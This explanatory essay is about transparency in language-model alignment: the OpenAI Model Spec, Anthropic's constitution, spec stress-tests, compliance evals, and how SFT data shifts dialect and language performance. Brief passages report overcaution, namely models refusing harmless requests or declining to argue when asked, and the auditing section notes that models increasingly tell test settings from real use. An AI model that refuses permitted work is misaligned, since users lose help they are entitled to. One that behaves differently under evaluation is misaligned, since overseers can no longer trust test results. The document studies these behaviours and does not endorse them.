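# Transparency about how deployed language models are aligned, and its value for releasing them to diverse users

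## What is decided when a language model is aligned

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. ChatGPT and Claude are products that run on such models. A developer first trains the model on a vast amount of text, much of it from the internet. The result is a *base model*, which is fluent and has absorbed many facts but is awkward to use for getting a question answered. *Alignment* here means the training and settings the developer then uses to make the model behave as intended. AI researchers also use the word for the separate, longer-term problem of keeping very capable systems under control.

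Much of the work of aligning a language model consists of choices that no calculation settles, such as which behaviours to aim for and which of two answers is better. An *alignment design decision* is any such choice by the developer that shapes how the model behaves. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, point out that developers have a high degree of control over these decisions, whereas the content of the base model depends largely on the text available online. Users see few of these decisions. It is an open question whether users, or anyone acting for them, would be better off if developers published these decisions, and answering it requires knowing what they are.

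### One question, from base model to product

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) introduced InstructGPT, an aligned version of the company's base model GPT-3. OpenAI asked both models to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 responded with more requests of the same kind, such as to explain gravity, relativity or the big bang, while InstructGPT's reply began "People went to the Moon, and they took pictures of what they saw". Jan Leike, who headed alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that the base model predicts how the text would continue on a random webpage, and a page with one such request may well contain several.

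The two outputs differ because of *post-training*, meaning all training after the base model. In 2022, OpenAI put post-training at less than 2% of the computation and data of the first stage, yet the people who compared answers preferred an aligned model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, also called its *weights*) to a base model with 175 billion. The 2% figure is now dated. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), gains in capability since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, so post-training now affects what a model can do as well as how it behaves.

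*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) sketches the alignment process from published accounts. It begins with the development team's choice of objectives: which behaviours to aim for, why, and how precisely to define them. Some developers publish a *behaviour specification*, a written account of how the model should behave. OpenAI calls its version the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its version a constitution. For the Moon question, such a document might settle how far the model may simplify before an answer becomes misleading. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) gives a more contentious example, in which a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. Under the Model Spec, the model should supply the plan, and first asking the user to justify the venture ethically counts as a violation. Another developer could have decided the opposite. The main decision at this stage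 is which behaviours to aim for, and which gives way when two of them conflict.

The next step is *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), in which the developer trains the model to imitate example answers to prompts, the texts it has to respond to. At OpenAI, *annotators* (people whom a developer pays or asks to write or judge answers for training) wrote such answers to prompts that customers had submitted. An annotator who explains the Moon landing to a six-year-old writes in some variety of English and with some notion of what six-year-olds know. The examples teach the model to answer a request instead of continuing it, but they can also teach it that variety of English and that notion of what children know. The developer therefore has to decide which prompts to use and who should answer them. The answers can also come from other models, whose text makes up several of the SFT datasets that Ryan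 and colleagues list.

In the next step, *preference tuning*, the model produces several answers to the same prompt, and an annotator marks the best one. Suppose one answer names the astronauts and mentions the American flag, while another mentions only the rocket and the rocks. Both are true, so the annotator chooses by taste or by following instructions. The records of these choices are called *preference data*. The developer can use them to train a *reward model*, which scores answers roughly as the annotators would, and then train the language model to give answers that score highly. The developer can also train the language model directly on the preference data.

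The main decision here is who judges the model's answers and what instructions they follow. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) describes a shift towards *AI feedback*, in which a model does the judging, mainly to reduce cost and variability. Model judges have their own biases, including a bias towards longer answers, which would be a poor guide to what suits a six-year-old.

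Last, somebody puts the model into a product. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this stage system integration, in which developers combine models with components such as a user interface or content filters. A *deployer*, an organisation that builds a product or service on a developer's model, usually adds a *system prompt*, which is a set of standing instructions that come before the user's own text. A science museum could tell the model to answer in two sentences and to mention the exhibits. The child would then read a different answer, although nobody had retrained the model. The main decision at this stage is which instructions and filters to add, and often someone other than the original developer makes it. Liao and Vaughan (2023) note in *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* that several parties may adapt one model in turn, so a claim of transparency has to specify whether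 it concerns the base model, an adapted model or the application.

Chalkidis presents his sequence as a sketch from which real projects may depart, with teams revising earlier choices as data come in. In the January 2026 post that introduced a new constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic reported using the document at various stages of training. Claude uses it to write training conversations and to rank possible responses. A single sentence in such a document can therefore influence both the example answers and the ratings, and an outsider who sees only the effect will have trouble telling whether it came from the examples or the ratings.

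### Decisions, test results, weights and explanations

Liao and Vaughan observe that transparency has no agreed definition, and the word covers several things that a developer can supply separately. Here it means disclosing who chose the objectives, who wrote and judged the answers, what instructions they were given, and what the developer added at release. Chalkidis read the public documentation of six model series and found it often unclear about who had chosen the objectives, with little information on the annotators' backgrounds.

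Test results don't explain how a model was aligned. If a developer reports that its model understands American English better than Nigerian English, a buyer in Lagos can use that, but still does not know whether the gap came from the example answers, the ratings or the base model. The two kinds of information are easy to confuse because developers tend to put both in one document, the *model card* or *system card*, which describes a model's training, tests, risks and limits. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* as a record of one or two pages, centred on measured performance across groups of people. They acknowledged that details of the training data might be impossible to provide in practice.

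Publishing the weights does not disclose the decisions either. Anyone can download an *open-weight* model, run it, study its internals and train it further. But Meta, for example, released the weights of Llama 2 Chat without the intermediate version that existed after SFT or the SFT and preference data. Ryan and colleagues could therefore not separate the effects of SFT from those of preference tuning in that model, although they could in the three other chat models they studied, whose intermediate versions were available.

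An explanation of a single answer is narrower still. It might show why InstructGPT mentioned pictures rather than rockets, but it covers only how the trained model produced that output. Even a good explanation leaves out the annotators who preferred short, concrete answers.

A behaviour specification discloses only some alignment decisions. OpenAI describes its own as "an interface, not an implementation". It sets out how the company wants the model to behave, but it leaves out the exact training recipe and does not cover the rest of the product.

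### Who might use the information

Five audiences matter, and they want different things from a developer.

- Users put questions to the model. They need to know how far to rely on an answer, and whether the model copes with their language or dialect.
- Deployers choose among models and build on them. Mitchell and colleagues expect them to compare candidates and to design their products with known weaknesses in mind.
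- Researchers and auditors look for faults and their causes. An auditor is someone who examines a system against set criteria, ideally from outside the company.
- Regulators and policymakers need to know how a system can fail people, and whether a developer has met its obligations.
- Some people feel a model's effects without ever using it. Liao and Vaughan mention the public figure whom an AI search engine describes to strangers. Such a person may want grounds for a correction or a remedy.

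Current transparency practices seem to serve users less well than policymakers or builders of AI products. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 250 users, 94 builders and 56 policymakers, and found that 28% of users felt these practices reflect their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers. The survey covered transparency in general, including labels on AI output and source citations, and it recorded opinions, not what people did with the information. It is decent evidence that users feel underserved, but it doesn't show that a description of how annotators were recruited would help them.

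### The argument for disclosing the whole pipeline

Ryan and colleagues close their paper by recommending that reporting ideally cover the entire alignment pipeline, not just the final model. They do not lay out their case in formal steps, so the version below is reconstructed from their discussion, with some gaps filled in.

1. Alignment decisions affect different groups of people differently.
2. Examining the finished model alone does not show which of these effects the developer intended, or at which stage they arose.
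3. People who receive information about the decisions can act on it.

Therefore, developers should disclose the decisions along the whole pipeline.

Ryan and colleagues support the first premise with their own measurements, which showed wider gaps between English dialects after alignment but also gains in several languages. They compared models that others had already trained and did not vary one decision at a time, so their results are stronger evidence for the effects of whole stages than for those of particular decisions. OpenAI had conceded something close to the premise in 2022. The company wrote that its procedure aligned InstructGPT with the preferences of its annotators and researchers, with some influence from its customers, and that this did not guarantee a fit with any broader group.

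The second premise conflates two questions that need different evidence. One is whether a model's behaviour was intended. Ryan and colleagues found that a reward model named Starling gave higher scores to answers claiming to come from English-speaking Western countries than to answers naming countries in the Middle East or Africa. The scores don't show whether anyone intended this. A behaviour specification can help readers tell intended behaviour from unintended, which OpenAI and Anthropic both give as a reason for publishing theirs. Both companies also warn that their models do not always behave as the documents describe.

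A statement of intentions is little help in finding out where an effect came from. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt et al., 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only submit inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds limited information about the system's inner workings, and white-box access gives full access to them, including the weights. Outside-the-box access covers development records, such as data, methods and internal test findings. This last kind lets auditors trace a problem to a dataset or a choice of method.

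*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a respectable opposing case. It defends black-box testing as the necessary minimum because it yields concrete evidence about the system under audit, and holds that the results are guaranteed to be faithful to how that system would behave in practice. "Guaranteed" now looks too strong, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models more often distinguish test settings from real use. Still, a hospital that only wants to know whether a model handles Bengali should test it in Bengali rather than rely on the history of its training data. Premise two holds for questions of intention and origin, but not everyone who chooses a model needs those answered.

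The third premise has the least evidence so far. Mitchell and colleagues list what they expect each audience could do with a model card, but they don't report observed use. It also matters who acts on the information. A parent with a question about the Moon will probably never read about annotator instructions, but a deployer who reads them might choose a better model on the parent's behalf.

Even if all three premises are granted, the conclusion also requires that the benefits of disclosure outweigh its drawbacks. Smith and colleagues list reasons companies may withhold details, including competitive advantage, intellectual property and exposure to lawsuits. Mitchell and colleagues themselves did not want model cards to force companies to reveal proprietary training techniques. Casper and colleagues discuss technical, physical and legal safeguards that could let auditors see sensitive records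 without leaking them, so someone could accept every premise and still prefer confidential inspection to publication.

How much disclosure is enough depends on its purpose. Ryan and colleagues call reporting of this kind essential for the responsible dissemination of aligned models to a diverse audience. Here, *responsible release* means releasing a model with enough information for others to judge whom it suits. This is narrower than the usual safety sense, which also covers dangerous capabilities and misuse. People need this information because a developer may have one audience in mind, while people almost anywhere can download the model or use it online. The standard does not require a developer to publish every training example. A company choosing a homework helper for Nigerian schools would want test results for Nigerian English and might also want to know whether anyone who speaks it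 had written or judged the answers.

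## The written objectives and who sets them

OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec in May 2024 and has revised it repeatedly, most recently on 18 August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the August update mainly concerned teenagers, questions that rest on false premises, and the model's capabilities and limits. The company announced no change to the order of priority among its rules or to how the model handles moral questions, both of which the version of 27 October 2025 covers in detail. Anthropic introduced a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026.

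### Rules, defaults and the order among them

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) begins with the company's goals, which include empowering users, preventing serious harm, and protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational damage. The rest consists of instructions to the model. Many come with a sample request and two answers, one that follows the rule and one that breaks it.

Every instruction has a level of authority, and when instructions conflict, the one with the higher level takes priority. OpenAI calls this the chain of command. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) divides a 2026 version of the document into 405 rules, and the last column of the table gives the paper's count for each level. OpenAI uses "developer" to mean a deployer, a customer who builds on its models.

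| Level | Where the instructions come from | Who can override them | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The Model Spec and OpenAI's detailed policies | Nobody | 190 |
| System | OpenAI, in the Model Spec or in messages it adds to a conversation | OpenAI | 15 |
| Developer | Deployers, plus some defaults in the Model Spec | Deployers can explicitly override the defaults | 5 |
| User | Users, plus some defaults in the Model Spec | Users and deployers can explicitly override the defaults | 87 |
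| Guideline | The Model Spec | Users and deployers, even by implication | 108 |

Root rules are mostly prohibitions. They concern catastrophic risks, direct physical harm, lawbreaking and attempts to undermine the chain of command itself. If two of them conflict, the model should default to doing nothing. OpenAI says it prefers to put as many instructions as possible at the guideline level, yet nearly half of the rules that Xie and colleagues counted are at the root level. The two may be consistent, since prohibitions have to be spelled out and a count of rules doesn't measure how often each one applies.

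Defaults apply when nobody has given an instruction. A user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing. The defaults of truthfulness and objectivity have user-level authority, so only an explicit instruction can change them.

In its own consumer products, including ChatGPT, OpenAI commits to never letting localisation override anything above the guideline level, except to comply with the law. ChatGPT may therefore adapt its tone for a reader in Jakarta, but it should not give that reader a more flattering account of a disputed event. The legal exception could be wide. OpenAI promises further transparency when local laws lead it to change a model's behaviour significantly. It encourages deployers to follow the same principles but does not require them to.

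### A custom that two countries judge differently

Suppose a user asks whether it is wrong for a man to have two wives, which is legal in some countries and a crime in others. Two of OpenAI's instructions could apply. On moral questions (OpenAI's example is whether euthanasia should be legal), the model should generally present the relevant laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. On fundamental human rights violations (the examples are genocide and slavery), it should state clearly that they are wrong. Polygamy falls somewhere between these examples. People could cite the same passage to expect a survey of views, if they see polygamy as a matter of marriage law, or a verdict, if they see it as a denial of women's equality.

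Other parts of the document narrow the choice. Declining to discuss polygamy would break a guideline against avoiding topics merely because they are sensitive. The closest worked example concerns the jirga, a council of elders that settles disputes in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan. In the compliant answer, the model explains why communities value the jirga and mentions criticism that some rulings fall short of international human rights standards. In the non-compliant answer, it recommends replacing the jirga with modern courts. The analogy between a council and a form of marriage is loose, but the most likely reading seems to be that the model should describe polygamy, report the human rights objections and leave the judgment to the user.

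A user could still ask for the strongest case on one side. A deployer running a religious advice service could instruct the model to answer from that religion's point of view, and OpenAI acknowledges that users may be unaware of such an instruction. Under the rule on balance, the model should give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it, but the rule does not specify whose acceptance counts. On polygamy, for example, the proportions would be very different if they were based on acceptance in Senegal rather than in Sweden.

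A framework written for a particular tradition would lead a model to answer the question differently. Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026), in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, built training data around principles from Islamic ethics, theology and jurisprudence. Under their framework, an answer on polygamy could reason from the Qur'an and established scholarship, and would separate points of broad consensus from majority and minority opinions. If the question assumed a particular idea of equality or harm, the answer could state that assumption and reframe the issue. Where the tradition leaves room for individual choice, the answer need not prescribe anything.

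Both frameworks aim for balance, but across different ranges of opinion. OpenAI wants its model to describe significant views from any source it considers reliable, while Sencar and colleagues want theirs to represent the legitimate positions within one tradition. Either model could produce a calm, even-handed answer, and a reader who didn't know the framework would have trouble seeing which views the answer left out.

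### From written principles to training

A written principle changes a model only if it affects the training data or the scoring of answers. The developer can turn the principles into practical rules for annotators to follow. Another method is *constitutional training*, in which the developer gives the principles to a model and has it write example answers or judge which of two answers fits the principles better. The developer can also train the model on the text of the principles, so that it can recall them and reason about them when it answers.

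Anthropic uses constitutional training for Claude. According to the company's earlier descriptions, summarised in *SpecEval* (2025), it trained its models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and used a constitution to instil traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness.

OpenAI leaves its training methods out of the Model Spec because they may change while the desired behaviour stays the same. It adds that no single method teaches everything in the document, since instruction-following, safety limits and personality often need different techniques. It also regards people, not the model, as the document's main audience.

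Sencar and colleagues documented in full how they turned principles into data. Over about a year, seven experts in three independent groups put questions to three language models and compared the answers side by side. They kept a question only if they judged at least one answer unacceptable. They then wrote a response from scratch, edited a model's answer or adapted outside sources. The work produced about 2,800 example answers in Arabic and English, and about 5,400 preference pairs.

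Domain experts compared the models' answers to 150 new questions without knowing which model had written which. They preferred the model trained on the example answers in 51.3% of judgments and the baseline in 14.4%. Adding the preference pairs made less difference. The experts preferred the model trained on both kinds of data in 28.0% of judgments and the one trained on example answers alone in 20.9%, a gap that could be due to chance (p = 0.166).

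So a few thousand examples can teach a model to follow a written framework, at least when people who know the framework well write them. The experts judged how well the answers fitted the framework, not whether Muslim users in general would prefer them. Sencar and colleagues say they did not try to represent the distribution of opinion among Muslims.

### Where the rules conflict or run out

Worked examples cannot anticipate every conflict. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for gaps in model specs. They started from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation" and "national sovereignty". They drew 150,000 random pairs and had three models write requests for which no answer could fully serve both values. The models also wrote variants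 of each request in which the user already leaned towards one of the two. One request was for a paragraph promising a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its costs, with no caveats. After removing failed attempts, the researchers had over 410,000 scenarios, from which they selected a more varied set of 300,000.

Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI then answered the requests. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers, from 0 for strongly opposing a value to 6 for strongly favouring it, and matched every response to a point on the scale. This gave twelve scores for each of the two values. The researchers calculated the standard deviation of each set of scores, which measures their spread around the average, and took the larger of the two as the disagreement score. They set the threshold for high disagreement at 1.5, which a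 request would just reach if half of the models scored 6 and the other half 3. More than 220,000 scenarios produced significant disagreement between at least two models, and over 70,000 divided most of them.

Zhang and colleagues tested five OpenAI models against OpenAI's own specification, which they described as the only detailed one then public. This test is more informative about a specification than disagreement between companies, which reveals little because the companies want different things. Three models from different companies judged by majority vote whether each response complied. They judged all five models noncompliant in 1.1% of randomly sampled scenarios and in 5.1% of scenarios where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly with one another. The researchers argue that when five quite different answers all fail, the rules are probably at fault.

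Their examples make this plausible. In one scenario, a user asks about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions. One response stressed fairness and another stressed the market. The judges found that both broke the rule on objectivity, though it is hard to say what a neutral answer would have been. In another scenario, a parent wanted a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model supplied one. One judge accepted it because nothing in it was false, and another objected that it left out well-established theories. Overall, the three judges reached only moderate agreement, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means complete agreement.

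Some of the other examples are less convincing. All the OpenAI models declined to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, which Zhang and colleagues consider inconsistent with the Model Spec's example of the tobacco company's business plan. But the essay would have to contain false statements, while a business plan would not have to.

Another weakness of the study is that models wrote the requests, scored the answers and judged compliance, so their habits affect every step. Xie and colleagues add that models may disagree because their training or abilities differ, even where the rules are clear, and that disagreement won't reveal a flaw in the rules if every model resolves it the same way.

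Xie and colleagues therefore examined the text directly. They grouped related rules of equal authority and had a language model search each group for a concrete situation in which no response could satisfy two rules at once, even allowing for exceptions and examples elsewhere in the document. The search found 13 candidates, and the researchers confirmed five by hand. In one of these, a user asks the model to add explanatory comments to code that contains a syntax error and to return only the code. One rule is that the model should leave alone whatever the user did not ask to change, and another is that code meant for use should run.

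Xie and colleagues found only five contradictions in 405 rules, far fewer than the thousands of difficult scenarios in the earlier study, but the two teams counted different things. Xie and colleagues counted a contradiction only when it was strictly impossible to follow rules of equal rank together, and their method may have missed some cases. Zhang and colleagues also caught vague wording. Whether polygamy violates a fundamental right is an example of such vagueness, since a model could answer either way and claim to have followed the rules.

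### Whether models follow the rules

OpenAI has tested its own models against the Model Spec with 596 prompts that cover 225 specific points in the document (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*). One prompt instructs the model to reply only with a single haiku, and the user then asks for three. GPT-5 Thinking grades each response five times on a scale from 1 to 7, using the Model Spec and a short note on what counts as compliance. A response passes if its median score is 6 or 7.

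| Model | Compliance |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute figures too seriously, because the prompts do not reflect how often situations arise or how much they matter. The prompts are also mostly simple, everyday requests. OpenAI wrote the rules, tested its own models and used one of them as the grader, although staff checked the prompts and grading notes by hand. The comparison between older and newer models is more useful, though it slightly favours newer ones because some rules did not exist when OpenAI trained GPT-4o. Guo and Wolfe break the results down by model and by section of the Model Spec, but not by the user's language or country, so a school in Lagos could not learn from them whether the model follows the rules as well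 for its pupils as for other users.

OpenAI gives several reasons why its models depart from the document. Training may lag behind a revision or accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and no training process can cover every situation. A model can also give the right answers during training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in a new setting. Publishing an objective is therefore not evidence that the model meets it.

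Stating priorities directly to a model does not reliably make it act on them either. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on 16 values that other researchers had condensed from OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents. The models ranked the values in the abstract, then chose between them in 3,000 moral dilemmas. Putting a model's own ranking into its system prompt did not reliably bring its choices closer to that ranking, and it moved the Claude models' choices further away.

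The format of the test also had a large effect. When one version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, had to pick a side every time, the correlation between its ranking and its choices was only about 0.2. The correlation rose to about 0.7 once the model could answer "equal" or "depends" in the abstract comparisons. When models could also abstain in the dilemmas, the correlation often fell to around zero because so many abstained. These rankings came from the models, not their developers, so the study is only indirect evidence about specifications. But it suggests caution with any test that scores "it depends" as a failure, particularly on questions about customs, where that may be the best answer.

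Outsiders also usually don't know which version of the text a model learned from, as Xie and colleagues note for the Model Spec. OpenAI says it usually writes the document for a point up to three months ahead, so the version online when a model comes out may describe behaviour the company has not yet trained into that model.

Revisions can change what counts as a fault. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, which presented the first version, listed "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among the default behaviours. The October 2025 version includes an example in which a user writes that taxes are bad and invites the model to change their mind, and a model that declines to argue breaks the rules. A user who met such a refusal could not tell whether OpenAI had trained the model on older rules or the training had failed. The public text may also omit details, though OpenAI says it is fully consistent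 with the behaviour the company intends.

### Who writes the rules

OpenAI has described in general terms who chooses its objectives, which Chalkidis often found unclear in developers' documentation. Anyone at the company can comment on the Model Spec or propose a change. Dozens of people have written parts of it, and many more from departments including research, safety, legal and communications have given input. A group from several departments approves the final text. OpenAI does not name the group's members or describe the countries, languages or religions they come from.

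The company reports that people can often reach real consensus once they write down the trade-offs precisely. But colleagues at one company have a lot in common, so their agreement on how to discuss polygamy, for example, would be weak evidence that users in Senegal and Sweden would agree.

The public has some influence too. OpenAI collects comments through feedback forms, follows published criticism and has made what it calls deliberate efforts to gather democratic inputs, including a programme named collective alignment. It states that many changes since the first version came from public feedback. However, its account does not link specific changes to specific groups of people, so outsiders cannot check whether the consultation altered a rule that matters to them. Xie and colleagues reported their five contradictions to the Model Spec's developers, who responded positively and began internal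 discussions. Those reports concerned the document's internal logic, though, and researchers can point out that two rules conflict without having any say in which should take precedence.

Sencar and colleagues are more open about who decided. Senior scholars among the seven experts developed the framework and refined it during the work. The paper lists the experts' fields, from jurisprudence to the philosophy of religion and science, and discloses that the project paid them per sample. Seven academics are a narrow group to define good answers for anyone, but a Muslim user who disagrees with the model's answers about marriage can at least learn whose scholarship they reflect.

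## Example answers and their effect on dialects, languages and opinions

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or training on example answers, is usually the first stage of post-training.

### How a model learns from example answers

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in an example answer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the weights to make the example's token more likely. Formally, training minimises the average of −log p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to the whole answer y given the prompt x.

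This formula does not distinguish between the substance of an answer and its style. If an example answer compares gravity on the Moon with kicking a soccer ball, training on it makes the model more likely to use both the comparison and the word "soccer", where a Nigerian writer would use "football".

Later training builds on SFT. In *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023), a model that skipped SFT and went straight to preference tuning failed to learn from the feedback at all. SFT can also determine much of a current model's behaviour. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) compared the production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with base versions given only SFT. The two sets of models scored similarly on safety tests, including how often they refused harmless requests that look harmful. The researchers warn against extending the result to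 other model families, and their tests did not compare groups of users.

The developer chooses the prompts and who or what answers them, and also decides what to filter out and how much of each source to use. For Zephyr, a chat model built on the base model Mistral, Tunstall and colleagues started with UltraChat, a set of 1.47 million dialogues that OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo generated. A model trained on all of it made capitalization mistakes and tended to begin answers with "I don't have personal experiences", even when someone asked how to clean a car. The team corrected the capitalization and filtered the set down to about 200,000 dialogues.

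*Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes Tülu 2, a chat model built on Llama 2 and trained on a mix of examples from eleven sources. The largest source was ShareGPT, a collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT, with about 114,000 of the 326,000 examples. The smallest was 140 examples written by hand in which the model answers questions about its name and its developers. The team left out one dataset because it had given poor results before, and removed any example that mentioned another model such as GPT-4 or Claude.

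Filtering out examples that show an unwanted trait often does surprisingly little to remove the trait from the model, according to Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* (2026). A published list of filters is therefore weak evidence of how the finished model behaves.

### Nine models and three varieties of English

Ryan and colleagues tested nine models at successive stages of training. Two were the base models Llama 2 and Mistral, and the other seven derive from them. All nine date from 2023, have about 7 billion parameters, and are much weaker than current systems.

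To test English dialects, Ryan and colleagues used transcripts of a word-guessing game played by American, Indian and Nigerian speakers. One player gives hints about a secret word or name without using certain forbidden words, and the other guesses. One American player hinted at Steve Jobs by describing a company owner on the level of Bill Gates and a symbol of a bitten fruit. The researchers kept the games in which the human partner had guessed correctly, cut each transcript just before that guess, and asked the model to guess instead. A guess counted as correct if it contained the right answer and none of the forbidden words.

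The table shows the gains in percentage points after SFT for the two models built on Mistral. Preference tuning turned Mistral SFT into the chat model Zephyr, and OpenChat into another chat model, Starling.

| Step | American English | Nigerian English | Indian English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral to Mistral SFT | 29.3 | 20.3 | 15.2 |
| Mistral to OpenChat | 36.3 | 27.9 | 20.3 |

Mistral began at about 8% for all three groups. Adding the gains puts Mistral SFT at roughly 37% for American, 28% for Nigerian and 23% for Indian English. Every group gained, but the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups grew from about 1 point to about 14. The largest gap among all the aligned models was 17.1 points.

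Mistral SFT is still the better choice of these two models for a Nigerian user. The gap matters more to a deployer with users in several countries, who might see an average gain of about 22 points and assume everyone benefited equally. Preference tuning changed the results far less. It significantly raised Zephyr's accuracy for American English but did not significantly change Starling's results for any group.

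Whether SFT created the gap is less certain. The base models were only 8% accurate in the games, perhaps because they could not follow the format, so a difference in how well they interpreted the speakers would hardly have shown. SFT may have exposed an existing weakness. The design of *DiaLLM* (2026), a study of adapting models to English dialects, rests on the similar view that post-training can shape what a model writes but cannot add dialect patterns missing from its weights.

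The three groups also played different games, so harder words or vaguer hints could account for part of the gap. However, in *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) still found gaps in newer models with matched texts in standard and African American English. Ryan and colleagues also did not count the dialects in the SFT data; their language-identification programs put all English in one category.

The same test was repeated on two models from Chinese companies, Yi and Qwen. Yi, which had undergone SFT but no preference tuning, gained 7.4 points for Indian English, 4.0 for American and 2.4 for Nigerian, so American speakers do not always gain most. Qwen's chat version at first seemed worse than its base model because it explained its guesses and hit the ten-token limit. With its normal chat format and a limit of 100 tokens, it did best in American English.

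Developers can use SFT to teach dialects deliberately. *DialectLLM* (2026) trained two newer models on generated dialogues in several dialects, and accuracy on the opening turn rose from 30% to about 90%. One model reached 93% on a response task with only a tenth of the training pool. However, the training examples had the same format as the test, so these results show that a model can pick up dialect patterns from examples but are weak evidence that speakers of those dialects would get better help.

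Example answers may be in a user's language but not their dialect. *Idiom Understanding as a Tool to Measure the Dialect Gap* (2025) tested eight French models on idioms, including those of Quebec. None reached the top group, and four did worse than random guessing on at least one test. The study attributes this to the fine-tuning data, which was machine-translated from English into standard French for some models and came from France for another. That is a likely cause, though the study did not test it by retraining the models on Quebec French.

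### Languages in a dataset meant to be English

Ryan and colleagues also tested models in Arabic, Bengali, English, Finnish, Indonesian, Korean, Russian, Swahili and Telugu, using two benchmarks. In Belebele, the model reads a passage and picks one of four answers to a question about it. In TyDiQA, it copies the answer out of a paragraph.

On Belebele, most languages improved significantly after alignment and none got significantly worse. On TyDiQA, Tülu and Starling improved in most languages, while Zephyr declined significantly in six of the nine. All the chat models got worse in Bengali: Llama 2 Chat by 12.7%, Zephyr by 9.7%, Tülu by 8.2% and Starling by 0.8%.

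The gains were a surprise, since the developers had mostly set out to make English assistants. To find out why they occurred, Ryan and colleagues ran two language-identification programs on each message in the SFT data and discarded the messages on which the programs disagreed. Of Tülu's data, 13.1% was not in English. The data contained 51 languages, and the most common after English were Spanish, French and Korean. Over four-fifths of the non-English messages came from ShareGPT, presumably because people all over the world had shared their chats. Ivison and colleagues had not explicitly included multilingual data, so nobody seems to have chosen this mix of languages.

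The programs found 71 Bengali messages among about 1.32 million, or about 0.005%. The paper gives this share as 0.000058%, which is roughly a hundred times too low. UltraChat, the source of Zephyr's SFT data, was 99.9% English and had no Bengali.

From this, Ryan and colleagues conclude that a little multilingual SFT data can have an outsized effect. The pattern is consistent with that conclusion, but the evidence is circumstantial. Even Zephyr showed no significant loss on Belebele in any language after its almost wholly English training, so practice in answering English questions may carry over to other languages. The published language counts cover only the ten most common languages and Bengali, leaving out Arabic, Finnish, Swahili and Telugu, so readers cannot check whether languages with more examples gained more.

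Ivison and colleagues tested their own models on TyDiQA, and their results are hard to reconcile with this conclusion. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 51.2 before any fine-tuning and 46.4 after SFT on the Tülu 2 mixture. An older mixture raised the score to 52.9, and ShareGPT alone lowered it to 24.0. If the foreign-language messages in ShareGPT had caused the gains, training on ShareGPT alone should not have lowered the score so much.

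The scoring may explain part of the conflict. Ivison and colleagues used F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer, whereas Ryan and colleagues used a trained classifier to judge whether two answers mean the same thing. A model that has learnt from ChatGPT to reply in full sentences could score lower under F1 even when its answer is correct. A claim that SFT improved a model "in most languages" can depend on how the researchers scored the test.

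### Comparing Tülu and Zephyr

Tülu and Zephyr come close to a natural experiment on SFT data. Their SFT data differed greatly, but both were trained on the same preference data, UltraFeedback, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which doesn't need a reward model. The table also includes Starling, which shares Zephyr's base model.

| | Tülu 2 DPO | Zephyr | Starling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Llama 2 | Mistral | Mistral |
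| SFT data | Eleven sources, including ShareGPT | UltraChat | Several sources, including ShareGPT |
| Share not in English | 13.1% | About 0.1% | Unknown, as the full set is not public |
| Preference data | UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | Nectar |
| Preference tuning | DPO | DPO | Through a reward model |
| TyDiQA after alignment | Better in most languages | Significantly worse in six of nine | Better in most languages |

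Tülu and Zephyr used the same preference data, so it cannot explain why Tülu improved and Zephyr declined. The base model could, since Tülu started from Llama 2 and Zephyr from Mistral, and the two may respond differently to the same training. Starling makes that less likely, because it also started from Mistral and still improved, but it differs from Zephyr in its preference data and tuning method as well. The main reason is probably the SFT data, though these datasets differ in many ways besides their share of other languages.

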